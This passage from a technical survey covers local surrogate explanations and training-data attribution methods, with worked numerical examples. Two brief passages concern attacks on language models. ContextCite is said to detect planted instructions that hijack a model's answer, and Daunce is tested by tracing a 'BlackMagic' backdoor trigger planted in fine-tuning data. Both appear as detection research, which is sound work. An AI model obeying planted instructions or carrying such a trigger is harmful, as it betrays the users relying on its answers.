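Training points may be far from the boundary, so *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) constructs inputs right next to it. It first adds a little random noise to the query to get about 150 nearby inputs. For each one, it runs an adversarial attack, an algorithm that looks for a very small change that flips the classification. A second attack starts from the flipped input and flips it back. The two results lie close together on opposite sides of the boundary, and *ABLE* fits a logistic regression to all the pairs.

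The coefficients show the direction of the boundary, but their overall size means little. ABLE fits the surrogate to class labels instead of probabilities, and a flat boundary separates the pairs perfectly. Making the coefficients larger would therefore always improve the fit unless they were penalized. In the sigmoid example, if the pairs were at 0.99 and 1.01, the unpenalized slope would grow without limit, although the model's log-odds have a slope of 10.

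Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on six datasets, with three kinds of neural network for each. The best version had an average R² of 0.91 between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's, compared with 0.50 for LIME. Some version of ABLE had the highest R² in 16 of the 18 cases. ABLE's explanations were also slightly more stable than LIME's. The top five features before and after a small change to the query had an average Jaccard index of 0.90 to 0.93, compared with 0.88 for LIME.

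These numbers make the fidelity comparison look much stronger than it is, because each method was tested on inputs from its own neighbourhood. ABLE's inputs were close to the query, while LIME's came from its own sampling procedure. The difference of 0.41 therefore reflects both the quality of the surrogates and the difficulty of the regions they had to approximate. Testing all the methods on the same inputs would separate the two.

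Three of the four attacks use the network's gradients, which a strict black box does not provide. The version that needs only the model's outputs had an average R² of 0.83 and took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME.

### MASALA: regions where the model is nearly linear

We could look for a region where a linear surrogate is likely to fit, instead of choosing a centre and a radius. *MASALA* (Anwar, Griffiths and colleagues) does this by plotting the model's predictions for the training points against each feature and dividing the feature's range into intervals where the predictions follow roughly a straight line. The grouping depends on the slope around each point, the value of the feature and the local density of the data. The surrogate is then a linear regression on the training points that fall in the same interval as the query for every feature.

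Looking at one feature at a time can miss interactions. Suppose the model is x₁x₂ and the values of x₂ are spread evenly around zero, independently of x₁. The predictions then have no average trend against x₁, so the method may treat the whole range as one linear region, even though the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which changes sign.

Requiring a match on every feature can also leave very few points. If there are 20 independent features and the query's interval on each contains half the data, about one training point in a million matches on all of them. More points match when the features are correlated.

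Anwar and colleagues compared MASALA with LIME and with CHILLI, a variant of LIME whose samples follow the training data more closely. They measured the average absolute difference between the surrogate's prediction and the model's at 20 queries. One model predicted the remaining life of aircraft engines, and the other the air temperature at Heathrow Airport.

| Method | Error, engine life | Error, temperature |
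|---|---|---|
| LIME, kernel width 0.1 | 70.8 | 0.00 |
| LIME, kernel width 1 | 67.0 | 4.66 |
| CHILLI, kernel width 0.01 | 67.2 | 0.00 |
| CHILLI, kernel width 1 | 60.5 | 1.09 |
| MASALA | 35.9 | 0.50 |

MASALA had by far the lowest error on the engine data. On the temperature data, LIME and CHILLI matched the model almost perfectly when their kernels were very narrow. But a flat line could also have zero error at the query, so a low error is weak evidence that the coefficients are right. LIME's coefficients varied greatly between repeated runs on the temperature data at a kernel width of 0.1. MASALA uses no random sampling, so it gives the same explanation every time, though that explanation can still be wrong.

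The experiment gives better evidence that no single width suits every query. For the engine model, CHILLI's error was lowest at different widths for different queries.

### Choosing the width of the region

A narrow region makes a linear fit easier but gives the user less information. *Understanding surrogate explanations* calls the size of the region its coverage and describes a three-way trade-off between coverage, fidelity and the complexity of the surrogate. A more complex surrogate can cover a larger region with the same fidelity. Shrestha and colleagues, for example, sample evenly from a ball around the query and fit a surrogate made of several linear pieces. This surrogate can follow a bend in the model but no longer gives the user one coefficient per feature.

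Examining many widths can be more informative than choosing one. *Understanding surrogate explanations* fits logistic surrogates to a neural network trained on the two crescents, using spheres of different sizes around the same query. The coefficient of one feature is positive in the largest sphere, turns negative as the sphere shrinks, and then changes little at the smallest sizes. Fitting 500 surrogates to different random samples at each radius also shows how much of the variation is due to sampling. A sign that holds over a wide range of radii is more useful than one that appears at a single radius.

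Another approach is to take a finished explanation and measure how far it holds. In the sigmoid example, the tangent at x = 0 stays within 0.01 of the model from about x = −22 to x = 0.54. This range shows the user that the model's behaviour changes somewhere above 0.54, which the tiny slope alone does not show.

*Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that searches for the largest cube centred on the query in which the explanation keeps a chosen level of fidelity. In one dimension the cube is a symmetric interval, so in the example it would run from −0.54 to 0.54. The algorithm samples inputs from a candidate cube and tries a larger cube if the explanation reaches the chosen fidelity at all of them. If it falls short at any input, the algorithm tries a size between that cube and the last one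 that passed. The most elaborate version concentrates its samples around the inputs where fidelity has been lowest so far.

The guarantee is probabilistic, because sampling can miss a small region where the explanation fails. If the explanation fails in 0.1% of a cube's volume, 1,000 samples drawn uniformly at random have a 37% chance of missing that region entirely, while 10,000 samples have less than a 0.01% chance.

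A cube must have the same width for every feature, so one sensitive feature limits all the others. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, use a box that gives each feature its own lower and upper limits. In the example, this would recover the full interval from −22 to 0.54, if the data extended that far. The user can then read off how far each feature can move. The standard might be 99% confidence that at least 99% of the box's volume is within the error limit. Checking one candidate box to this standard takes 459 random inputs, all of which must be within the error limit.

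Finding the largest box is much harder than checking one. Havasi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, even approximating it takes a number of model runs that grows like the number of ways to choose half the features, which is 252 for 10 features and about 155 million for 30. Their algorithm therefore returns a large box that may not be the largest. It first finds an interval for each feature alone, then combines features in steps, using the earlier intervals to limit the search.

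### Fitting on one distribution and evaluating on another

If the test inputs come from the fitting distribution, a fidelity score measures how well the surrogate matches the black box on inputs that the method generated, which may differ from the inputs the user cares about.

In an experiment with 50 queries on a neural network's boundary, Burger fitted each surrogate to 3,000 random inputs and tested it on another 4,500, all drawn from a normal distribution around the query with a standard deviation of 1. The overall score hid the errors near the query because it averages the errors in each region, weighted by the region's share of the test inputs.

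| Distance from the query | Share of test inputs | Average squared difference | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 | 0.005 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 | 0.015 |
| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.0437 | 0.034 |
| All | 100% | 0.0536 | 0.054 |

The region closest to the query contributed less than a tenth of the total. The result was almost the same whether the surrogate learned from the network's probabilities or only from its class labels. The experiment also shows that centring the samples on the boundary is not enough. Every query was already there, but with a standard deviation of 1, the fit mostly reflected inputs far from the centre.

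This problem gets worse quickly as the number of features grows. With ten features and the same distribution, about one sample in 700 million would fall within 0.3 of the query. The fit would then have no data in that region, and an overall score would contain no information about it.

Burger recommends first choosing an evaluation distribution that suits the explanation's purpose, then reporting the error both near the query and across the whole neighbourhood. This advice applies to most of the comparisons above. A surrogate for the boundary should be tested on inputs near the boundary, and a surrogate for small changes to the query should be tested on inputs very close to the query.

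### Artificial inputs and impossible records

Artificial inputs can describe impossible cases. Burger measured how often this happens with five numerical features from the Adult census dataset: age, years of education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 records, he generated 5,000 inputs with each of three methods and counted those with physically impossible values, such as a negative age or more than 168 working hours in a week.

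| Method | Share breaking a constraint |
|---|---|
| Independent normal noise for each feature | 72.9% |
| Normal noise with the correlations of the data | 73.2% |
| Sampling from the 150 nearest training records | 0% |

Most violations were negative capital gains or losses. If both values are zero in the query, normal noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative three-quarters of the time. Preserving the correlations doesn't help, because the noise still extends below zero. The violation rate depends heavily on the choice of features. For a different set of six features, without capital gains and losses, only 0.2% of LIME's samples broke a physical constraint.

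An input can also be possible but very unusual. In breast tumour data, average radius and average perimeter have a correlation of 0.998. When Burger added independent noise to these two features, 66% of the resulting inputs were unusual compared with the real tumours. Noise that followed the correlation reduced this to 12%. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) found that LIME's samples differ significantly from the training data, and that in some cases larger differences went with lower fidelity. It suggests sampling training records near the query instead.

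Burger tested this idea on a random forest. Surrogates fitted to records drawn from the 150 nearest training records had an average squared error of 0.0064 on nearby held-out records, compared with 0.0172 for surrogates fitted to LIME's default samples. The feature with the largest coefficient differed between the two methods in 90% of cases. These results strongly suggest that LIME's default samples are a poor choice for describing how the model treats similar real people.

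However, closeness to the query probably matters more here than plausibility. Shuffling each feature separately within the nearby records, as described earlier, broke up real combinations of values but kept the values close to the query's, and it barely changed the error. Burger notes that LIME's samples differed from the real records in several ways at once, so the test cannot isolate one cause. The evaluation inputs were also real records, which favours surrogates fitted to real records.

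### When real data are too sparse

Real records are plausible, but there may be too few of them near the query. Each of Burger's resampled neighbourhoods contained 1,500 records, but they were repeated draws from only 150 training records, plus the query. Drawing more samples cannot fill a gap between those records. If the model has a sharp step there, the surrogate can only describe the overall change across the gap.

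Correlated features are a related difficulty. Radius and perimeter nearly always change together in real tumours, so a surrogate fitted to real tumours cannot reliably separate their coefficients. Artificial inputs can separate them, but only by including tumours with impossible shapes. The combined effect of the two features is enough to predict how the model will treat real patients, but unrealistic inputs are necessary to find out which of the two the model uses or to test its behaviour on corrupted data.

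Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, take the strictest position in favour of real data. They count a feature's score as valid only if it comes from an unmodified dataset drawn from the distribution on which the model operates. LIME and the usual versions of SHAP fail this test, while MAPLE passes. Li and Ting accept that artificial inputs can reveal how a model behaves across the whole input space, but think this has few practical uses.

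DFAX explains a prediction without fitting a surrogate. It divides the dataset by the black box's predictions and estimates how common the query's value of each feature is in each group. A feature's score is the density of the query's value among records with the same predicted class as the query, minus its density among all other records. For example, if the model accepts an applicant whose income has a density of 0.5 among accepted applicants and 0.2 among rejected ones, income scores 0.3.

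Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets by replacing features with random values, starting with those each method ranked most important. If the ranking is good, the model's probability for the predicted class should fall quickly. The average probability during the replacement was 0.32 for DFAX, 0.46 for the next best method, 0.52 for SHAP, and 0.57 for both MAPLE and a random ranking. DFAX was also the fastest method in their tests.

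The results are impressive for a method that never queries the model on new inputs, but they do not show that its scores describe local behaviour. The test replaces features with random values, so it measures the effect of large changes. A correct slope can do badly on this test, because a feature with a small effect near the query may have a large effect when its value changes completely. The test also uses the kind of unrealistic inputs that the definition rules out for building explanations, although Li and Ting argue that evaluation is a separate matter.

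DFAX can also give misleading scores that a local fit can avoid. If a model uses x₁ but ignores a closely correlated feature x₂, DFAX gives both features similar scores. If the predicted class depends only on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and their values are spread evenly around zero, DFAX gives both features a score of zero because each value is equally common in both classes.

### How well local fits generalise

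A surrogate fitted to a few real records may match the model on those records but be wrong about others nearby. LIME can reduce this risk by generating more samples, but methods such as MAPLE and LIMIS reuse one fixed dataset for every query. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) derives a limit on how much worse such surrogates can be on new records.

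They measure error at a real record x, using surrogates built for queries x′ near it. If g with subscript x′ is the surrogate for the query x′, the error is the average of (f(x) − gₓ′(x))² over real records and nearby queries. This keeps the evaluation on realistic inputs. Leaving out constants and a logarithmic factor, their result is

error on new records ≤ error on the m records used for fitting + ρR.

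R measures how flexible the surrogates are, and for linear models it typically shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, from 1 if they are all the same to √m if none overlap.

In a simple case where each neighbourhood contains a share s of the data, ρ is 1/√s. The last term then shrinks like 1/√(sm), where sm is the number of records in a neighbourhood. With 10,000 records and 1% of them in each neighbourhood, this factor is 1/√100, or 0.1. If each neighbourhood contains only one record, the factor is 1 and the limit is useless. Wider neighbourhoods reduce this term but usually increase the error on the fitting records, because the model is less linear over a larger region.

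Li and colleagues found this pattern when they explained neural networks trained on several regression datasets. As the neighbourhood widened, the error on the fitting records rose steadily, the error on new records fell over part of the range, and the gap between the two mostly narrowed. The narrowest neighbourhood is therefore not always the best, even for a local explanation. For data with very many features, such as images, practical neighbourhoods may hardly overlap, and the theorem then gives no useful limit. The theorem also concerns the average over many queries, so it gives no guarantee for the explanation of a single prediction.

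The theorem also requires that the records used to fit the surrogates were not used to train the black box. Li and colleagues followed this rule in their experiments by splitting the test data in two, fitting the explanations on one half and testing them on the other. A black box may fit its training labels closely, including their errors, so its outputs at training points can be a poor guide to its behaviour between them. MAPLE and LIMIS could avoid this problem by using held-out records, but an influence-weighted fit cannot. Removing a record that the model never trained on has no effect, so every held-out record would get a weight of zero.

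## How the two kinds of explanation differ

LIME and SHAP describe a trained model as a function of its inputs, while training-point influence describes how the training data produced that function. Neither description determines the other, and datasets of three points are enough to show this.

### Same model, different influence

Suppose we fit a line by least squares to training points at x = −1, 0 and 1. If their labels are −2, 0 and 2, the line is 2x and passes through all three points. If the labels are −1, −2 and 3, the line is again 2x, but it misses every point. The two models give the same output for every input, so LIME and SHAP return the same explanation for both if they use the same samples and baseline.

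If we remove the point at x = 1, the prediction there stays at 2 in the first dataset, because the other two points still lie on y = 2x. In the second dataset, the line through the other two points is y = −x − 2, so the prediction falls to −3.

Two sets of labels can also give different fitted lines but the same training-point influences. For example, subtracting 2x from the second set of labels gives 1, −2 and 1. The fitted line is now flat, but removing any one point changes the prediction by exactly as much as before.

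| Labels at x = −1, 0, 1 | Fitted line | Change at x = 1 from removing each point |
|---|---|---|
| −2, 0, 2 | 2x | 0, 0, 0 |
| −1, −2, 3 | 2x | +1, +1, −5 |
| 1, −2, 1 | 0 | +1, +1, −5 |

More samples would not help LIME or SHAP distinguish the first two models, because both methods use only a model's outputs. Exact influence scores can't distinguish the last two, even though raising x raises the prediction in one and leaves it unchanged in the other.

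Which explanation is useful depends on what the user might change. A rejected loan applicant who wonders whether a higher income would help needs the slope and can ignore how the model was trained. An auditor who suspects that a batch of mislabelled records caused the rejection needs the influence of those records, because the slope does not show which training data produced it.

An influence-weighted fit doesn't reliably answer either question. For the first dataset, all its weights are zero, so every line fits equally well, while for the second it returns the correct line, 2x. With a curved model, it can give contradictory answers about the same function. Suppose we fit a quadratic to points at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The labels (4, −1, 6, −5, 6) and (6, −5, 6, −1, 4) both give exactly x², whose slope at x = 1 is 2. The influence-weighted fit at x = 1 has a slope of 1.68 for the first set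 of labels and −1.35 for the second. An explanation of how the model responds to x should be the same both times. The change in slope shows that something in the training data differs, but not which points are influential.

### The regression they share

Despite this difference, the calculations can be almost identical. LIME for text and images, Kernel SHAP and datamodels all remove some items at random, record the output, and regress it on a list of ones and zeros that shows which items remained. All three fits minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and differ mainly in the items and the weights. Zhang and colleagues note that the items can be input features, training points or components of the model.

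| Method | Items removed | How to get one output | Weights on the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Words or super-pixels | Run the model | Larger for samples close to the query |
| Kernel SHAP | Features | Run the model, often several times to average over background data | Shapley kernel |
| ContextCite | Sentences in the context | Run the model | Equal |
| Datamodels | Training points | Train a new model | Equal |

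ContextCite is a good example of how little the mathematics depends on the items. It explains a language model's answer by the text supplied with the question, such as an article the model was asked to summarise. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe these steps:

1. Split the context into sentences and keep each one with a probability of one half.
2. Run the model on the shortened context and record the probability it gives to its original answer.
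3. Convert this probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better.
4. Repeat with other random selections, usually 32 in total, and fit the regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to zero.

In one case, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression would need at least 99, but fewer can be enough because most statements depend on only a few sentences. The number of runs needed is roughly proportional to the number of relevant sentences and grows only with the logarithm of the total. In the 98-sentence case, two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the effect of removing both was about the sum of their separate effects.

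Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two language models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets for summarising and question answering. They measured how much the answer's probability fell after removing the top-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative, including removing one sentence at a time. Scores based on the model's attention weights came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. ContextCite can also find planted instructions that hijack a model's answer, and it gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

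The sentences that scored highest with the Shapley kernel mattered less to the answer than those that scored highest with equal weights, especially when there were few runs. This is a reason to prefer equal weights for finding important sentences with few runs. It is not evidence against Shapley values, because 32 runs can estimate them only roughly when there are many sentences.

ContextCite assumes that sentences' effects add up. This fails when several sentences contain the same information, as it does with duplicate training points. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding back a few runs to check whether the linear model predicts them.

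ContextCite never changes the model's weights, so it explains a fixed model, as LIME does, even when the context consists of worked examples that serve as training data for the question. If the model learned a fact in training, a context sentence that states it can score near zero. Tracing the fact to its source in the training data would require training-point influence.

### Access and cost

LIME and Kernel SHAP require only running the model, although many versions also use a sample of data to choose replacement values. A customer or regulator can therefore use them without the developer's help. Computing influence usually requires the training set and either the model's gradients or a way to retrain it.

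| Method | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, Kernel SHAP | Model outputs | Often thousands of runs per explanation |
| ContextCite | Probabilities of the model's own answer | 32 runs per answer |
| Influence functions | Training data, weights and gradients | One Hessian solve per query and a gradient for every training point |
| Datamodels | Training data and learning procedure | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs, shared by all queries |
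| Daunce | Training data, losses and usually fine-tuning | 50 to 200 extra models, shared by all queries |

The largest difference is the amount of computation that retraining requires. Ilyas and colleagues trained each small image classifier in only 17 seconds on one graphics processor, but training 300,000 of them still takes about 59 days of processor time. Most users of a large language model cannot retrain it even once.

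TRAK is a faster way to estimate influence. It approximates the network by a function that is linear in its parameters, compresses the gradients with random projections, and applies a formula for removing one point. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) reports that the method can be as effective as datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves that the linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential points from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy even that distinction. The proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training points, which excludes most large networks.

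### Daunce: influence without gradients

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates influence without gradients. It creates many slightly different versions of a model by fine-tuning it on random subsets of its training data. It measures each version's loss on a training point and on the query, and uses the covariance of the two losses as the influence score. If three versions have losses of 1, 2 and 3 on a training point and 2, 4 and 6 on the query, the covariance is 2. A training point whose loss does not vary with the query's loss scores zero.

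This works because a small random change to the training objective moves the parameters by a random amount Δθ. To first order, the loss on point i changes by ∇Lᵢ·Δθ, so the covariance of two losses is ∇Lᵢᵀ Cov(Δθ) ∇Lⱼ. If the perturbations are independent and the Hessian H equals the average outer product of the loss gradients, Cov(Δθ) is proportional to H⁻¹, and the covariance of the losses is proportional to an influence function. Pan and colleagues found that dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the losses, which gives a correlation, worked slightly better, probably because it reduces the scores of outliers.

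The full version of Daunce adds a gradient term to the fine-tuning objective. Pan and colleagues dropped this term for models whose gradients are hidden, and applied the simplified version to three of OpenAI's GPT models through the company's fine-tuning service. They first fine-tuned each model on 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 500 of which contained the word "BlackMagic" and a refusal in place of the answer. When the trigger word later produced a refusal, the highest-scoring training examples consistently included some of the altered questions. They checked only a few randomly chosen queries, and the test was fairly easy because the altered examples shared a distinctive word and an identical answer.

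Fine-tuning requires more than the black-box access that LIME needs. For users who can only run the model, Pan and colleagues optimise the wording of an added prompt instead of changing the weights. This version has a weaker link to influence because the derivation assumes that the weights change. Both versions also need the candidate training examples, so they can find which of a company's own fine-tuning records affected an answer, but can't search the undisclosed text on which OpenAI originally trained the model.

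### Testing agreement with retrained models

A fidelity test keeps the model fixed and changes the input. The standard test of influence keeps the input fixed and changes the training set. Park and colleagues introduced it as the linear datamodelling score, or LDS:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, for example half of it each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the query.
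3. Predict each output by adding up the influence scores of the points in that subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual outputs, then average it over many queries.

An LDS of 1 means that the points' scores, added up over each subset, put the retrained models' predictions in the right order. Here a point's score is the effect of including it, which is minus the effect of removing it. For the labels −1, −2 and 3, the scores at x = 1 are −1, −1 and 5. The three subsets of two points have total scores of 4, 4 and −2, and the lines fitted to them predict 3, 3 and −3. The totals and the predictions have the same order, so the LDS over these subsets is 1.

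The same scores have an LDS of 1 for the labels 1, −2 and 1, whose line is flat, so we can't infer the slope from a perfect LDS. The surrogate 2x matches the first two models at every input, but we can't tell from it that removing a training point changes only one of them. We therefore can't infer influence from high fidelity, or fidelity from a high LDS.

Passing the LDS also does not justify using influence to weight a surrogate. In the quadratic example, the influences were exact, so they would correctly rank the models retrained without each point. Yet the surrogates weighted by them had slopes of 1.68 and −1.35, when the correct slope was 2.

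An LDS measures different things depending on what the experimenter removes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the same formula for ContextCite, but they remove sentences from the input and leave the model unchanged, so their LDS tests fidelity and requires no retraining.

For training data, the test is expensive and noisy. Park and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to 500 trained models, while *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) puts the typical cost of such tests at hundreds or even thousands of retraining runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how random variation between training runs lowers the score. If λ is the variance between runs on the same subset divided by the variance between subsets, and each output is an average of R runs, then the measured correlation is

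true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

On CIFAR-10 the median λ was 3.43. At that value, even a perfect method would reach a correlation of only 0.48 if each subset were used for one training run, and 0.77 if each were used for five. The formula applies to ordinary correlation, but Vary and colleagues found that rank correlation behaves similarly. Estimating the noise from two runs per subset and correcting for it reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retraining runs.

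This makes low scores harder to interpret. Daunce scored 0.13 on CIFAR-10, and a curve fitted to its results for different numbers of models levels off at 0.16. Both figures are far below 1, though Daunce did better than TRAK and about as well as a strong approximation to influence functions. The gap may come partly from noise and partly from real errors in the influence scores.

Yang and colleagues found that when training labels contain little noise, models trained on different subsets behave alike, and several influence methods get similar scores. In the extreme case, with labels −2, 0 and 2, every subset of two points gives the same prediction, so there is no order to predict and the LDS is undefined.

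The LDS adds up individual scores, so it can also miss interactions. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The output is 1 if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. All four groups play the same role, so any method that treats them alike gives them equal scores. Every pair of groups then has the same total, even though training on only groups 1 and 3 gives an output of 1 and training on only groups 1 and 2 gives 0.

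Some researchers use other tests, such as counting how many of the most influential training points they must remove to change a predicted class. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) combines such tests with practical tasks such as finding wrong labels. None of these tests or tasks measures whether a linear surrogate matches the model on nearby inputs.

### DualXDA: linking features to training points

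A list of influential training images doesn't show which parts of those images matter. DualXDA (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by producing two heatmaps for each training image, one on that image and one on the query.

Like representer points, DualXDA writes a class score as a sum of weighted similarities between the query and the training images. To get this sum, it replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose score is usually close to the original network's. It then divides each training image's contribution among pixels by working backwards through the network one layer at a time, once for the query and once for the training image.

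In one example, a network correctly classified a photograph of a wolf. An ordinary heatmap showed that the ears and fur supported the classification but the eyes and snout counted against it. The training images that counted most strongly against "wolf" were all of foxes, and the paired heatmaps highlighted the eyes and snout in both animals. The network had apparently learned to associate that kind of face more with foxes. The ordinary heatmap could not have shown the link to foxes, and a list of fox photographs would not have shown why they counted against "wolf".

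Yolcu and colleagues also erased parts of a handwritten 2 to check the heatmaps. Removing the upper arc reduced the contributions of three training images with a similar arc by about 67%, compared with 51% for two images without one. Removing the base had a larger effect on the other two. These results support the heatmaps, but the check involved only one digit and five training images, and the contributions all came from the substitute classifier. It did not test how the network would behave if retrained without those images.

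The contributions are related to influence. Yolcu and colleagues prove that, for nearly all training points, a contribution equals the rate at which the classifier's score changes as the point's weight is reduced, with the sign reversed so that supporting points are positive. Like representer points, the contributions leave out each image's effect on the earlier layers. Even so, DualXDA had the third-highest LDS of nine methods on a dataset of animal photographs. After preparation, it takes at most 4 milliseconds per query, while the original method of estimating influence functions took 35 minutes on the animal photographs.

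*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) similarly links predictions to regions of particular training images. It reports that the method reveals when a model relies on a small image patch as a shortcut, which conventional methods failed to expose. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides predictions among training points, model parameters and training steps, but not among input features.

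### Tracing an explanation back to training points

We can ask which training points are responsible for the feature explanation, instead of showing both kinds of explanation side by side. In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, Artelt and Hammer (2024) call a set of training points influential if removing it and retraining the model would change the explanation substantially. The explanation can be any quantity calculated from the model, including a LIME or SHAP coefficient.

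To avoid retraining for every set of training examples, the algorithm trains a model on one example at a time. It recalculates the explanation after each step and assigns the change to the example just used. It then averages these changes over many passes and random orders.

The algorithm was tested on the cost of recourse, which is how much a person's features would have to change to reverse an unfavourable decision. The datasets covered 442 diabetes patients and 1,000 loan applicants. Removing the training points that the algorithm identified, and then retraining, lowered the average cost in almost all cases. Removing the points most important to accuracy often raised it. The points that shape an explanation can therefore differ from those that make the model accurate. Removing the algorithm's points also reduced accuracy, though by less than removing the points most important to accuracy.

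For a local linear explanation, the natural quantity to trace is the slope. With the labels −1, −2 and 3, the slope is 2. Removing each point in turn changes the slope and the prediction at x = 1 as follows:

| Removed point | Change in slope | Change in prediction at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | +3 | +1 |
| (0, −2) | 0 | +1 |
| (1, 3) | −3 | −5 |

The points at −1 and 0 have the same influence on the prediction, so an influence-weighted fit would give them equal weight, but only the point at −1 affects the slope. Calculating the slope without using influence, then tracing it to the training points, keeps the coefficient faithful to the model and shows how it depends on the data. This method requires access to the training set and a separate explanation for each retrained model, unless an approximation can replace the retraining.
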